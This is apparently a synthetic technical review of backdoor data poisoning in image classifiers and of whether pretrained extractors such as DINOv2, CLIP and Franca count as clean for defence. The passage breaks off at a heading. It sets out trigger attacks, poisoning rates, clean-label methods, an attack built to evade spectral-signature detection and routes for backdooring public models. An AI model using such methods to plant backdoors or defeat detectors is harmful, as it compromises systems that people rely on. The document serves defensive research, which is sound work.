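# Clean feature extractors in backdoor defence: which pretrained models qualify and how far they can be checked

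## Backdoor poisoning and the role of the feature extractor

A backdoor attack tampers with a model so that it behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the most studied method for image models is to poison the training data. The attacker alters a small share of the examples, and whoever trains a model on them unknowingly builds in the backdoor.

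Some backdoor defences examine suspect data with a feature extractor, the part of a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers. The defender wants a clean extractor, meaning that neither poisoned examples nor an attacker has influenced its weights. Nearly all the evidence about these defences comes from image classification, much of it from one small dataset, and it may not carry over to text or audio.

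*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is the classic demonstration of a backdoor. It describes a classifier of US street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a particular sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Accuracy on unmarked signs fell by less than 1%. A buyer who tests such a model on held-out photographs will not notice the backdoor, because none of the photographs has the sticker.

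### One poisoned dataset

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as truck, dog and deer. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose an attacker picks 500 training images at random from the nine classes other than deer, paints a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom-right corner of each, and changes their labels to "deer". The white square is the trigger, and deer is the target class, the class the attacker wants triggered images to receive. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) describes the same square, but poisons 5% to 20% of the images. The 500 images in this example are 1% of the training set, which is one of the five standard poisoning rates (0.1% to 10%) in *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences.

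The square covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, and only one image in a hundred has it. Poisoned images make up a larger share of the target class, where 5,500 images are now labelled "deer" and one in eleven of them shows something else. Whoever receives the collection has a suspect dataset, which is a labelled training set that they must use but cannot trust.

Two numbers describe the model that comes out of training. Clean accuracy is its accuracy on the 10,000 test images as they are. For the attack success rate, one stamps the white square onto the 9,000 test images that do not show deer and counts how many the model calls deer:

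attack success rate = (stamped non-deer images classified as deer) / 9,000

Some studies add the trigger only to the 1,000 test images of a single source class. Under either method, the attack success rate can be above zero without a backdoor, because clean models also misclassify some images. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained on correct labels and found that 6.1% of triggered dog images were classified as cats, compared with 0.1% of triggered truck images classified as deer. An attack success rate of 6% is therefore little evidence of a dog-to-cat backdoor but considerable evidence of a truck-to-deer one.

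In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 500 marked and mislabelled images to CIFAR-10, all from one source class, with marks as small as a single pixel. The attack success rate ranged from 89.8% to 99.9%, depending on the classes and the mark. Clean accuracy stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, compared with 92.67% after training on clean data. With 250 images the attack was less reliable, with success rates from 74.2% to 99.8%.

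Heavier poisoning also barely lowers clean accuracy, so clean accuracy is a poor test for a backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a patch attack to 10% of CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell only from 91.19% to 90.46%, while the attack succeeded on 99.93% of triggered images. Seddik and Seddik (2026) found a similar effect in theory by solving a one-neuron model exactly in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. In their model, the change in clean accuracy depends only on the square and higher powers of the poisoned share, so it is close to zero when that share is small.

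### Dirty labels and clean labels

The 500 stamped images are dirty-label poison because their labels are wrong, and a person can see the error in a truck labelled "deer". In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct. The attacker typically takes images that already belong to the target class and alters only the pixels.

Clean-label attacks, which leave the labels correct, are harder to carry out. If a photograph of a deer has a white square in the corner, the network can predict the label from the deer alone, so it is less likely to rely on the square. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes one remedy, in which the attacker first distorts the image with small, calculated changes that mislead a classifier and then adds the trigger. Even then, the attacker needs many poisoned images. When Zhu and colleagues poisoned a tenth of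 the target class, or 500 images on CIFAR-10, two clean-label attacks had success rates of only 48.18% and 1.78%. With half the class poisoned, the rates were 70.50% and 95.44%.

In return, the attacker gets poisoned images that people usually miss, so checking the data by eye is not a reliable defence. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected the output of 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the altered images that kept their original labels.

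### What each side can do

In most of this literature, the attacker can only alter training examples before handing them over, and the defender controls the architecture, the training code and the loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce). Studies differ on what the attacker knows. In Tran and colleagues' work the attacker knows the network design and the training algorithm, while in Zhu and colleagues' main experiments the attacker has only the dataset. Poisoning real collections seems plausible. Han and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an adversary could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, a web-scale image collection, by buying expired domains that its index still pointed to.

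The defender controls all of training. Dey and Islam give the defender the images, their labels and access to any public pretrained model. The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or whether an attack took place.

Other defences require a set of verified clean examples, which is expensive to obtain, and even slight contamination can undermine them. Han and colleagues report that a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones pushed one detector's performance below the random baseline. The methods they list need between 100 and 10,000 clean examples.

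A defender who uses a ready-made feature extractor does not need this stock of verified images, but must trust whoever trained the extractor. An attacker who supplies the extractor has far greater powers than those described here.

### Extractor, head and feature space

An image classifier has two parts. The feature extractor f turns the image into a vector, and the last layer l, called the head, turns the vector into a class. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) write this as F = l ∘ f in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. The head computes one weighted sum of the features per class and picks the class with the largest sum.

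The feature extractor is much larger than the head. ResNet-18 is a common convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image. Averaging its final feature map over all positions gives 512 numbers per image, called pooled features. A head for ten classes needs 5,130 parameters, while the extractor has about eleven million. Most of what the network has learned about images, including triggers, is in the extractor.

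The vectors live in a feature space, where one can measure how alike two images are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (1, 2) and (2, 4) have similarity 1, the maximum, while (1, 2) and (2, −1) have similarity 0. In a good feature space, two trucks have high similarity, and a truck and a deer have low similarity. Among the 500 stamped images, a truck labelled "deer" has a different label from its neighbours if its features are still close to those of other trucks, but not if they are now close to those of deer.

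Freezing an extractor means keeping its weights fixed while training a new head on top. Poison in the suspect dataset can then distort the head but not the features. Huang and colleagues note that freezing loses some accuracy because the features never adapt to the task.

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new data, usually for a short time, to adapt its weights to a new task. This tends to recover the lost accuracy. But if the new data is the suspect dataset, any poisoned examples in it can also change the extractor's weights, so a clean extractor may not stay clean.

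Self-supervised learning trains an extractor on inputs without human labels, so a false "deer" label does not affect the training. A common method makes two altered views of an image by cropping and recolouring it, then trains the network to give both views similar vectors.

### The defender's problem

Older defences look for poison in the features of a model trained on the suspect dataset. The spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues is typical:

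1. Train a classifier on the suspect dataset.
2. For each class, compute the feature vectors of all images with that label and subtract their mean.
3. Find the direction in which these vectors vary most, and score each image by its squared extent along that direction.
4. Delete the highest-scoring images, one and a half times as many as the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones, and retrain from scratch.

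In their CIFAR-10 tests with 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after the deletion, and the trigger worked on the retrained models about as rarely as on models trained on clean data. However, the defender has to guess the maximum number of poisoned images, and the rule applies to every class. A guess of 500 means deleting 750 images per class, or 7,500 in all.

The same procedure failed on raw pixels. It needs features in which training has already amplified the trigger, so it works only after the model has learned the backdoor, and the attacker can influence those features. Qi and colleagues exploited this with an attack that leaves some images containing the trigger correctly labelled and varies the trigger among the rest, so that the poisoned images no longer form a group these defences can identify.

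Another kind of test, the label audit, checks whether an image's label fits its position in feature space. The poisoned model's feature space works poorly for this test even when the attacker doesn't try to evade it. Dey and Islam showed this with an attack called FLIP, which changes training labels but not images. Flipping 1,500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels installed a backdoor that made the model classify 94.7% of dog images with the trigger as cats. Their audit finds each image's 20 nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and records the share whose label differs from the image's. They ran the same audit on the same labels in different feature spaces. The score is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned example looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one; guessing gives 0.5.

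| Source of the features | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Frozen DINOv2, a public self-supervised model | 0.967 |
| ResNet-32 trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |

The last row is a control, since a defender who had the correct labels would not need an audit. The same architecture does very well when it does not have to fit the false labels, which rules out the explanation that supervised training (training on labels) gives poor features for this purpose.

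The result is strong for one dataset and an attack that puts no trigger into the training images, so it does not show how well a frozen extractor handles a trigger such as a white square. Not every test improves when a frozen extractor replaces the poisoned model. Activation clustering, an older method that ignores labels within a class and looks for a separate group, scored 0.903 inside the target class on the poisoned model's features and 0.122 on DINOv2's. It relies on structure that the backdoor creates, which is absent from a frozen extractor's features.

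For tests that do use labels, a clean extractor provides a feature space that the attacker has not influenced. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) describes CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, as a "weak but clean classifier". A defender can measure how weak CLIP is as a classifier, but calling it clean relies on an assumption about how someone else trained it.

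A defender needs to answer three questions before relying on such a model. Why would an extractor trained without poisoned data fail to reinforce the trigger, when the white square is still in the image? Which models qualify, given that some were trained on labelled photographs, some on unlabelled ones, and some on the suspect dataset itself with its labels removed? And how can someone who downloads an extractor know that nobody has planted a backdoor in it?

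## Why an extractor that never saw the poison does not amplify the trigger

Training on a poisoned dataset changes the feature extractor as well as the head. In the CIFAR-10 example, the white square barely moves an image in feature space at first, but by the end of training it outweighs everything else in the picture. An extractor trained without the 500 stamped images does not undergo this change.

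### How poisoned labels build a trigger detector

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Let z be the feature vector of a training image with label y, let w_k be the head's weights for class k, and let p_k be the probability that the network currently gives to class k. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gradient descent pushes z in the direction

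w_y − Σ_k p_k w_k

Suppose a truck image stamped with the trigger is labelled "deer", and the network gives it a 90% probability of being a truck and 10% of being a deer. Training then pushes the image's features in the direction 0.9 × (w_deer − w_truck), towards deer and away from truck.

Training cannot change the features of one truck image alone, because all images share the extractor's weights. Only about 56 of the 5,000 trucks have the square, so moving all trucks towards deer would raise the loss on the rest. Moving only images with a white square in the corner lowers the loss on all 500 stamped images and barely affects it on the others. Stamped trucks, ships and frogs have little in common except the square and the label, so the weight updates they produce add up on the square and mostly cancel on everything else. The extractor therefore learns to detect the square and to move images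 that contain it towards deer.

This happens early in training because the square is much easier to recognise than a deer. Zhu and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a two-layer shortcut from the image to the classifier of a deeper CNN and training both on poisoned CIFAR-10. In the first epochs (passes through the training data), the shortcut had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deep branch. After one epoch, most images with a patch trigger formed a tight cluster in the shortcut's features, but they were more scattered in the deep branch's features, often near their true classes.

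Without the 500 stamped images, the first step of this process never happens. Some clean photographs may have a bright corner, from an overcast sky for instance, but they have many different labels and so don't push the model consistently towards deer. Gradient descent therefore has no consistent signal linking the square to the target class.

### A model with an exact solution

Seddik and Seddik turn this argument into mathematics with a model small enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs scatter around the points μ and −μ with Gaussian noise. The attacker takes a share π of the +1 class, shifts each of these inputs by the same displacement (the trigger), and relabels them −1. The classifier is a single neuron,

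f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

which predicts +1 if f(x) is positive and −1 otherwise. Training fits w, β and c by least squares. The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far x extends along a direction u, squares the result and multiplies it by β/2. If u points along the trigger, this squared term is large for triggered inputs and small for most others, so it can work as a trigger detector.

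The results depend on three quantities. S is the distance of each class centre from the midpoint between the classes, and A is the length of the trigger displacement, both measured in units of the noise. ρ is the cosine of the angle between the trigger and the direction that separates the classes.

Without poison, least squares sets β to exactly zero for every choice of u, so the clean model has no trigger detector, even if its feature happens to point along the trigger. Its attack success rate is Φ(−S − Aρ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a trigger unrelated to the classes, ρ is zero and the rate is Φ(−S), which is the model's normal error rate. A trigger that points towards the target class (ρ < 0) raises the rate even in a clean model. With S = 1.5, A = 4 and ρ = −0.5, the rate is Φ(0.5), or 69%. Seddik and Seddik do not count this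 as a backdoor, but a defender who relies on a clean extractor is still exposed to it.

With poison and ρ = 0, the detector appears. For small π and a feature that points along the trigger,

β ≈ −(π/2) K A², where K = (1 + 2S²) / (1 + S²)

The minus sign means that a strong response pushes the input towards −1, the attacker's class.

The paper compares two regimes. In the linear regime, β stays at zero and training can adjust only w and c, as when a linear head sits on fixed features. In the feature-learning regime, u has turned towards the trigger and β is free to grow. The poison lowers the score of a triggered input through two terms:

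- linear read-out: (π/2) K A²
- learned detector: (π/4) K A⁴

The linear term contains A² because the weight along the trigger grows in proportion to A and the trigger displaces the input by A. The detector's term contains A⁴ because β grows with A² and multiplies the square of the displacement. Doubling the displacement therefore multiplies the linear read-out's contribution by 4 and the detector's by 16.

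When S = 1.5, the clean accuracy is 93%. If 1% of the +1 class is poisoned, the linear read-out contributes 0.0085 at A = 1 and the detector contributes 0.0042. At A = 2, the detector contributes more than the linear read-out, 0.068 compared with 0.034. Neither contribution is yet large enough to change the label of a typical +1 input, whose score in the clean model is 0.69.

These expressions hold only while the poison's effect is small. For larger triggers, the paper's exact formulas give the following attack success rates, compared with 6.7% without poison:

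| Trigger displacement A | Linear regime | Feature-learning regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 8% | 10% |
| 4 | 11% | 47% |
| 8 | 28% | 91% |

The linear regime is still vulnerable to a strong trigger. As the trigger grows, both regimes approach nearly the same ceiling, about 98.5% in this example, but the linear regime reaches it only with a much stronger trigger. To use 100 times fewer poisoned examples, an attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the one that learns features.

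### Frozen features, random and pretrained

Seddik and Seddik also examine a random, frozen feature direction u. In d dimensions, its overlap with the trigger is typically 1/√d of the maximum, or about 1/55 for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 pixel values. Least squares then gives the squared term almost no weight, and the neuron behaves like the linear classifier.

A pretrained extractor is frozen but far from random. Its features respond to edges, corners and patches of brightness because these help with ordinary images, and some may overlap with a white square much more than a random direction would. The paper finds that the detector becomes the easier route for the attacker once this overlap exceeds roughly π^(1/4) of its maximum. This threshold is about 32% when the attacker poisons 1% of the source class and 10% when the attacker poisons 0.01%. The theory therefore does not guarantee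 that a good pretrained extractor will respond to the trigger as weakly as a random one, and its overlap with a given trigger has to be measured.

The model also idealises feature learning by assuming that u points at the trigger. The assumption is reasonable, because when the authors trained u by gradient descent along with everything else, its overlap with the trigger was between 0.6 and 0.95 of the maximum. They report close agreement between the formulas and trained neurons on MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10, but they trained those neurons on points drawn from Gaussians fitted to the datasets, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. A more realistic test compared the same neural network with nearly fixed features and with features that could adapt. The network with adaptable features needed a smaller trigger at every poisoning rate.

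### Where the poisoned network puts triggered images

Unlike a single neuron, a deep network has a feature space worth measuring. In *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, Granziol (2026) trained a 110-layer CNN on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the images poisoned and class 0, airplane, as the target, then compared the features of clean and triggered images just before the head. For each class, the table gives the distance from the class's mean feature vector to that of clean airplanes. The last column is the spread of the triggered images divided by the spread of the clean ones.

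| True class | Distance, clean | Distance, triggered | Ratio of spreads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automobile | 5.9 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Deer | 5.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Frog | 6.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| Truck | 5.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

The other five non-target classes show the same pattern. The trigger removes 70% to 80% of the distance to the target class, and the triggered images cluster more tightly than clean images of the same class. A plot of the raw pixels did not separate poisoned automobiles from clean ones, so the network creates the shift.

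Triggered airplanes also moved, ending up 1.9 from the clean airplane mean, farther than the triggered images of any other class. The trigger therefore seems to send all images to a compact region beside the target class rather than to its centre. This would explain why older defences can often find poisoned images as a separate group within the target class.

Granziol attributes the movement to neural collapse, a known effect in which training to near-zero error draws the features of each class together around their mean. Training therefore draws a mislabelled truck towards the mean of the target class along with the other examples. He measured only one architecture and did not compare it with a network trained on clean data. The previous section partly provides that comparison with a poisoned and a clean ResNet-32, though for a different attack.

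### What follows for a clean extractor

Training without poisoned examples creates no link between the trigger and the target class. Adding the trigger to an image should therefore shift a clean extractor's features towards that class no more than the trigger's visual content does by itself. For a small white square, this shift should be small.

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) tested the original CLIP model, trained on 400 million samples, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. CLIP's accuracy was 59.60% and the attack success rate was 0%, although the same attack worked on versions of CLIP trained on poisoned data. The test covers only one attack, so it does not rule out a backdoor in CLIP with a different trigger.

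A clean extractor often responds to the trigger even though it does not amplify it. Zhu and colleagues passed CIFAR-10 images with a patch trigger through a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and plotted the features in two dimensions. The patched images occupied a sparse and fairly isolated region, whereas in a randomly initialised ResNet-18 they were mixed in with the clean images. Pretraining apparently produced features that respond to the patch but do not tie it to a particular class.

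*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found almost the opposite. The boundary between poisoned and clean images was clear when the whole network was fine-tuned, but it blurred or disappeared when only a head was trained on a clean, self-supervised ResNet-18 with the same data. The two studies pretrained their extractors differently and took features from different layers, and two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances. A defender cannot assume either that poisoned images will stand out in a clean feature space or that they will blend in.

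### Heads on frozen clean extractors

A head trained on poisoned labels can use any trace of the trigger that remains in the extractor's features. Suppose the white square changes an image's feature vector from z to z + δ, where δ is small and similar for trucks, ships and frogs. The score for deer then changes by w_deer · δ, where w_deer is the head's weight vector for deer. Training on the 500 false labels moves w_deer in the direction of δ until this term outweighs the evidence for a truck, even though the extractor has not moved the image's features towards those of deer.

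Zhang and colleagues measured how well this works before applying any defence. Their head had three linear layers, and they poisoned a fifth of the images in the target class, compared with one in eleven in the running example. They used the patch attack from *BadNets* and the Blended attack, which mixes a faint second image into the whole photograph. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs.

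| Suspect dataset | Attack | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 85.04% | 92.21% |
| CIFAR-10 | Blended | 84.84% | 89.12% |
| GTSRB | BadNets | 77.51% | 91.12% |
| GTSRB | Blended | 77.57% | 83.14% |

A second set of undefended GTSRB runs gave higher attack success rates, 96.36% and 92.10%. Freezing a clean extractor and training a head on the suspect dataset therefore does not defend against the backdoor.

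Linear classifiers are easy to backdoor even without an extractor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, attacks on a linear support vector machine, which separates classes with the widest possible margin, had a success rate above 99% on both MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. These datasets make the attack easy because the corners of the images are nearly always black, so a white square there is a very strong signal. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, a single poisoned example can backdoor a linear classifier. This result does not carry over directly to a head on a frozen extractor, because the attacker chooses a pattern of pixels but the extractor determines what the head receives.

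A formula from Granziol's paper shows how much depends on that. He studies kernel regression, which scores a new input by its similarity to the training examples under a fixed measure, much as a head does on frozen features. If m poisoned examples are almost identical to one another, they shift the score of a triggered input by approximately

s × m / (c + m)

where s is the similarity between that input and the poisoned examples (1 for identical inputs) and c is the strength of the regularisation, which holds the model back from fitting individual examples. With c = 100, the shift is 0.50s for 100 poisoned examples and 0.83s for 500, and it never exceeds s. Adding poison cannot make up for low similarity.

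A poisoned network raises s by giving triggered images similar features. A clean extractor does not do this, so its features for stamped trucks and stamped ships still differ. The formula assumes near-identical examples, so it is only a rough guide here. The success rates of around 90% suggest that even an unamplified trace of the trigger is often enough for a head to learn the backdoor.

### Evidence that the trigger stays weak

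Other measurements by Zhang and colleagues show that a clean extractor changes how quickly poisoned images are learned, even if the final classifier still responds to the trigger. When they trained a whole network from scratch, it learned the poisoned images faster than the clean ones, as the amplification argument predicts. When they trained a head on a frozen clean extractor, BadNets images took about as long to learn as clean images, and Blended images took longer.

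Anti-backdoor learning, a defence that looks for poisoned images among those with the lowest loss, therefore had few to find. On GTSRB, the 1,960 images with the lowest loss (5% of the dataset) included no poisoned images under either attack. The 3,920 with the lowest loss included 36 poisoned images under BadNets and none under Blended.

The spectral-signature method also did badly. On CIFAR-10, it flagged 50% of the BadNets images and 37% of the clean ones. The method needs an amplified trigger, which the clean extractor did not provide. A clean extractor therefore makes some older detection methods worse. It helps only if the defender uses it to audit labels and removes the poisoned images before training the head.

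### Fine-tuning on the suspect dataset

If a defender fine-tunes a clean extractor on the suspect dataset, the poisoned labels influence its features just as they would in training from scratch.

*Using Interleaved Ensemble Unlearning to Keep Backdoors at Bay* (Li, 2024) provides the undefended baselines. Li started with a self-supervised vision transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. Only the fine-tuning data was poisoned, at a rate of about 10% for most attacks, and fine-tuning ran for ten epochs at a low learning rate. The table shows averages over 11 attacks. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

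| Fine-tuning dataset | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.43% | 99.58% |
| GTSRB | 95.20% | 99.53% |
| TinyImageNet | 66.04% | 96.82% |

The trigger in the running example, a white square in the lower right corner, had a success rate of 97.51% on CIFAR-10. Li measured similar success rates for the same trigger on other architectures, with 95% to 97% for four other transformers and 94% to 95% for two CNNs. WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern, was less effective, succeeding on 72.81% of triggered CIFAR-10 images.

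The trigger also became easy to learn again. Li fine-tuned a small network made from only the first layer of the pretrained transformer. Its confidence was above 0.95 on 95% of the images with the white square, compared with 5.6% of clean images. Poisoned images had no such advantage when the extractor was frozen.

An attack's success can also depend on how many layers fine-tuning changes. *Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) uses concepts such as "engine" as triggers instead of pixel patterns, and introduces the poison while fine-tuning the last few layers of CLIP on CIFAR-10. The attack success rate was close to 100% when more than six layers could change and lower with fewer. The paper explains that training fewer layers leaves too few adjustable weights and too little room to alter the deeper features. Fine-tuning only a few layers may therefore weaken an attack, but the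 frozen-extractor results above show that an attack can succeed even when none of the extractor's layers change.

A trigger is difficult to remove once an extractor has learned it. *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* proposes repairing a poisoned CLIP by fine-tuning it on selected data. The repaired model's accuracy was 58.20%, close to the original's 59.60%, but the trigger still worked on 13.87% of images, compared with 0% for the original. A defender who wants the higher accuracy of fine-tuning would do better to keep one copy of the extractor untouched, use it to examine the suspect dataset, and fine-tune a second copy only on the images that pass.

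## Which pretrained models qualify as clean

Keeping an untouched copy of an extractor helps only if that copy was clean to begin with. Papers on these defences often call the extractor "clean" or "trusted" without further argument. The description runs together four conditions, and an extractor can meet some of them while failing others:

- Unseen labels: no label in the suspect dataset influenced the weights.
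- Unseen images: no image in the suspect dataset influenced them either.
- Trigger-free pretraining: the extractor's own training data contained no planted trigger.
- Authentic weights: the file that the defender loads is the one that the maker released.

Even without knowing an extractor's history, a defender can guarantee that it has never seen the dataset's labels. Dey and Islam call DINOv2's features label-independent because they chose the extractor before looking at the data, kept it frozen and never gave it a label from the dataset. Their audit tests little beyond this condition, because the FLIP attack changes only the training labels, not the images.

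The dates usually establish that an extractor was not trained on the suspect images. An extractor released in 2023 cannot have learned from photographs that someone stamped with a trigger in 2026. The dates are weaker evidence if the suspect dataset came from the web, where poisoned images may have been online for years before anyone collected them. Some defenders deliberately give up the condition that the extractor has not seen the suspect images. Huang and colleagues, for example, train their extractor on those images after removing the labels.

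Trigger-free pretraining is the hardest condition to establish, because the defender needs access to the extractor's training data and some way to search it. Checking that the weights are authentic is easier if the maker publishes a checksum, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, which the defender can compare with the downloaded file's checksum. A match gives no information about the training data.

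Zhang and colleagues list three ways an extractor can acquire a backdoor, two of which correspond to these conditions. A data supplier can poison the pretraining data, or a third party can fine-tune a backdoor into a clean extractor and upload the result to a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone can share models. Third, a dishonest maker could edit the weights before releasing them. An extractor edited this way would meet all four conditions and still contain a backdoor, so the conditions are sufficient only if the maker is honest.

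### DINOv2, DINOv3 and Franca

DINOv2 is a family of vision transformers from Meta. In *DINOv2* (2023), Oquab, Darcet and colleagues explain how they trained it. Two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, receive different crops of the same image. Each copy converts its crop into a probability distribution over a large set of learned prototypes, and training reduces the loss

L = − Σ p_t log p_s

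where p_t and p_s are the teacher's and the student's distributions. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. A second loss hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for them. Neither loss involves a label.

The training set has 142 million images. About 17 million (12%) come from public datasets that Meta included whole. Most of these are from ImageNet-22k, which has 14.2 million photographs and contains most of the 1,000-class ImageNet-1k. The other 125 million come from a web crawl. Oquab and colleagues removed near-duplicates from about 1.3 billion crawled images, then searched the rest for images similar to those in ImageNet and about twenty smaller datasets. For example, they took the 32 crawled images most similar to each of the 1.28 million training images in ImageNet-1k, which contributed 41 million images.

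Their filters blurred faces and removed unsafe links and sexual content, but did not check for triggers. A crawled photograph of a truck with a small white square in the corner would still resemble the trucks in ImageNet, so the search would probably select it.

Outsiders can read this recipe and the image counts for each source dataset, but they cannot examine the images, so they have to trust that the pretraining data contains no triggers. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza et al., 2025) compares the openness of nine vision models and lists DINOv2's training data as neither public nor downloadable.

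The published counts are more useful for checking whether the model has seen particular images. They conflict on CIFAR-10. One list in the DINOv2 paper includes it among the datasets used to search the crawl, but the detailed breakdown of the training set omits it. Either way, CIFAR-10 was not among the datasets that Meta included whole. At most, Meta used it to find similar images in the crawl, and Oquab and colleagues discarded crawled images that closely matched the training or test images of their benchmarks.

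*Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) uses DINOv2 to defend a classifier against a poisoned copy of ImageNet-1k. DINOv2 had already been trained on the clean originals of most of those images, though not on the poisoned versions. This overlap does not help the attacker, but it may make the defence look better than it would on a company's private photographs.

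Three recent defences use DINOv2. Dey and Islam chose two of the smaller versions, which have 22 million and 87 million parameters and produce 384 and 768 numbers per image. Sabolić and colleagues used the largest, with 1.1 billion parameters. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, use public models such as DINOv2 and CLIP as reference extractors to judge whether another extractor's output for an image is plausible. They call the references' outputs "clean, uncorruptible", but they assume this and did not test it. Sabolić and colleagues are more cautious and advise defenders to download such models from trusted providers or to pretrain them with procedures that resist poisoning. Downloading from a trusted provider makes it likely that the weights are authentic, but the provider cannot guarantee that the 125 million crawled images in DINOv2's training data are free of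 poison.

DINOv3 came from the same company two years later and relies even more on data that outsiders cannot see. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered these using DINOv2's features and sampled evenly across the clusters to get 1,689 million. They then added images similar to those in selected datasets, and several complete public datasets. ImageNet-1k alone supplied 10% of the training batches. Instagram had already moderated the posts for harmful content, but that would not catch a small trigger.

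DINOv2 helped select this data for DINOv3, so the two models are not independent. If DINOv2 put an image in the wrong cluster, that changed the image's chance of reaching DINOv3. Meta trained the smaller versions of DINOv3, which most people download, to imitate a model with about 7 billion parameters, so they also depend on how that model was trained. *UltraBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of ultrasound images, tests four of these versions, with 86 million to 307 million parameters. Two are ConvNeXt models, which are CNNs, so a defender can now get CNN features from Meta that were learned without labels.

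Franca is an attempt to match DINOv2 with open data. Venkataramanan and colleagues trained it on ImageNet-22k, which they call ImageNet-21K, and on 600 million images from the public LAION-COCO collection. They released the code and the final and intermediate weights. A defender who suspects a particular trigger can search this data for it, which nobody outside Meta can do for DINOv2. Such a search does not show that the data is free of other triggers, and checking every image by eye is not feasible because 600 million images would take 19 years at one per second.

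### CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Training moves the vectors of an image and its caption closer together and moves them away from the vectors of other pairs in the batch. It does not use the suspect labels, so CLIP meets the condition of unseen labels. However, captions act much like labels, so an attacker who controls both an image and its caption can try to link a trigger to a word. OpenAI has not released the pairs, so a defender cannot check whether they include the suspect images or planted triggers.

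Unlike DINOv2, CLIP has the practical advantage of being able to classify without a head. It compares an image's vector with those of short descriptions of the classes and picks the closest, so the suspect labels cannot influence the result. Sabolić and colleagues used a classifier of this kind as a baseline. Its clean accuracy was 94.2% on CIFAR-10, 74.1% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) and about 69% on ImageNet-1k. The attack success rate never exceeded 0.6%, so this model had no strong link between the tested triggers and their target classes. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* uses the same kind of classification to judge the suspect labels.

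OpenCLIP is an open replication of CLIP, trained on LAION's collections of image-text pairs. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*, describe how LAION assembled the largest of these:

1. Search web archives for images with accompanying text, which yields 20 to 30 billion candidates.
2. Download them and remove broken files and duplicates, which leaves 12 to 15 billion.
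3. Keep the pairs that CLIP judges to match, which leaves 5.85 billion.

Anyone can obtain the result, and Venkataramanan and colleagues list OpenCLIP's data as both public and downloadable. But LAION distributes links to the images, so a download made today may differ from the training data. The last step also makes OpenCLIP depend on CLIP, much as DINOv3 depends on DINOv2. A defender who finds that OpenCLIP and CLIP agree therefore has less confirmation than two independent models would provide.

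SigLIP 2, Google's counterpart to CLIP, is as closed as CLIP. Its main dataset, WebLI, is proprietary, and Venkataramanan and colleagues list neither model's training code as public. According to Siméoni and colleagues, its training involved more than 40 billion image-text pairs. Chen and colleagues use SigLIP's loss function to train their detector, but they name only DINOv2, CLIP, AIMv2 and Qwen2-VL as reference models.

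### Networks trained with ImageNet labels

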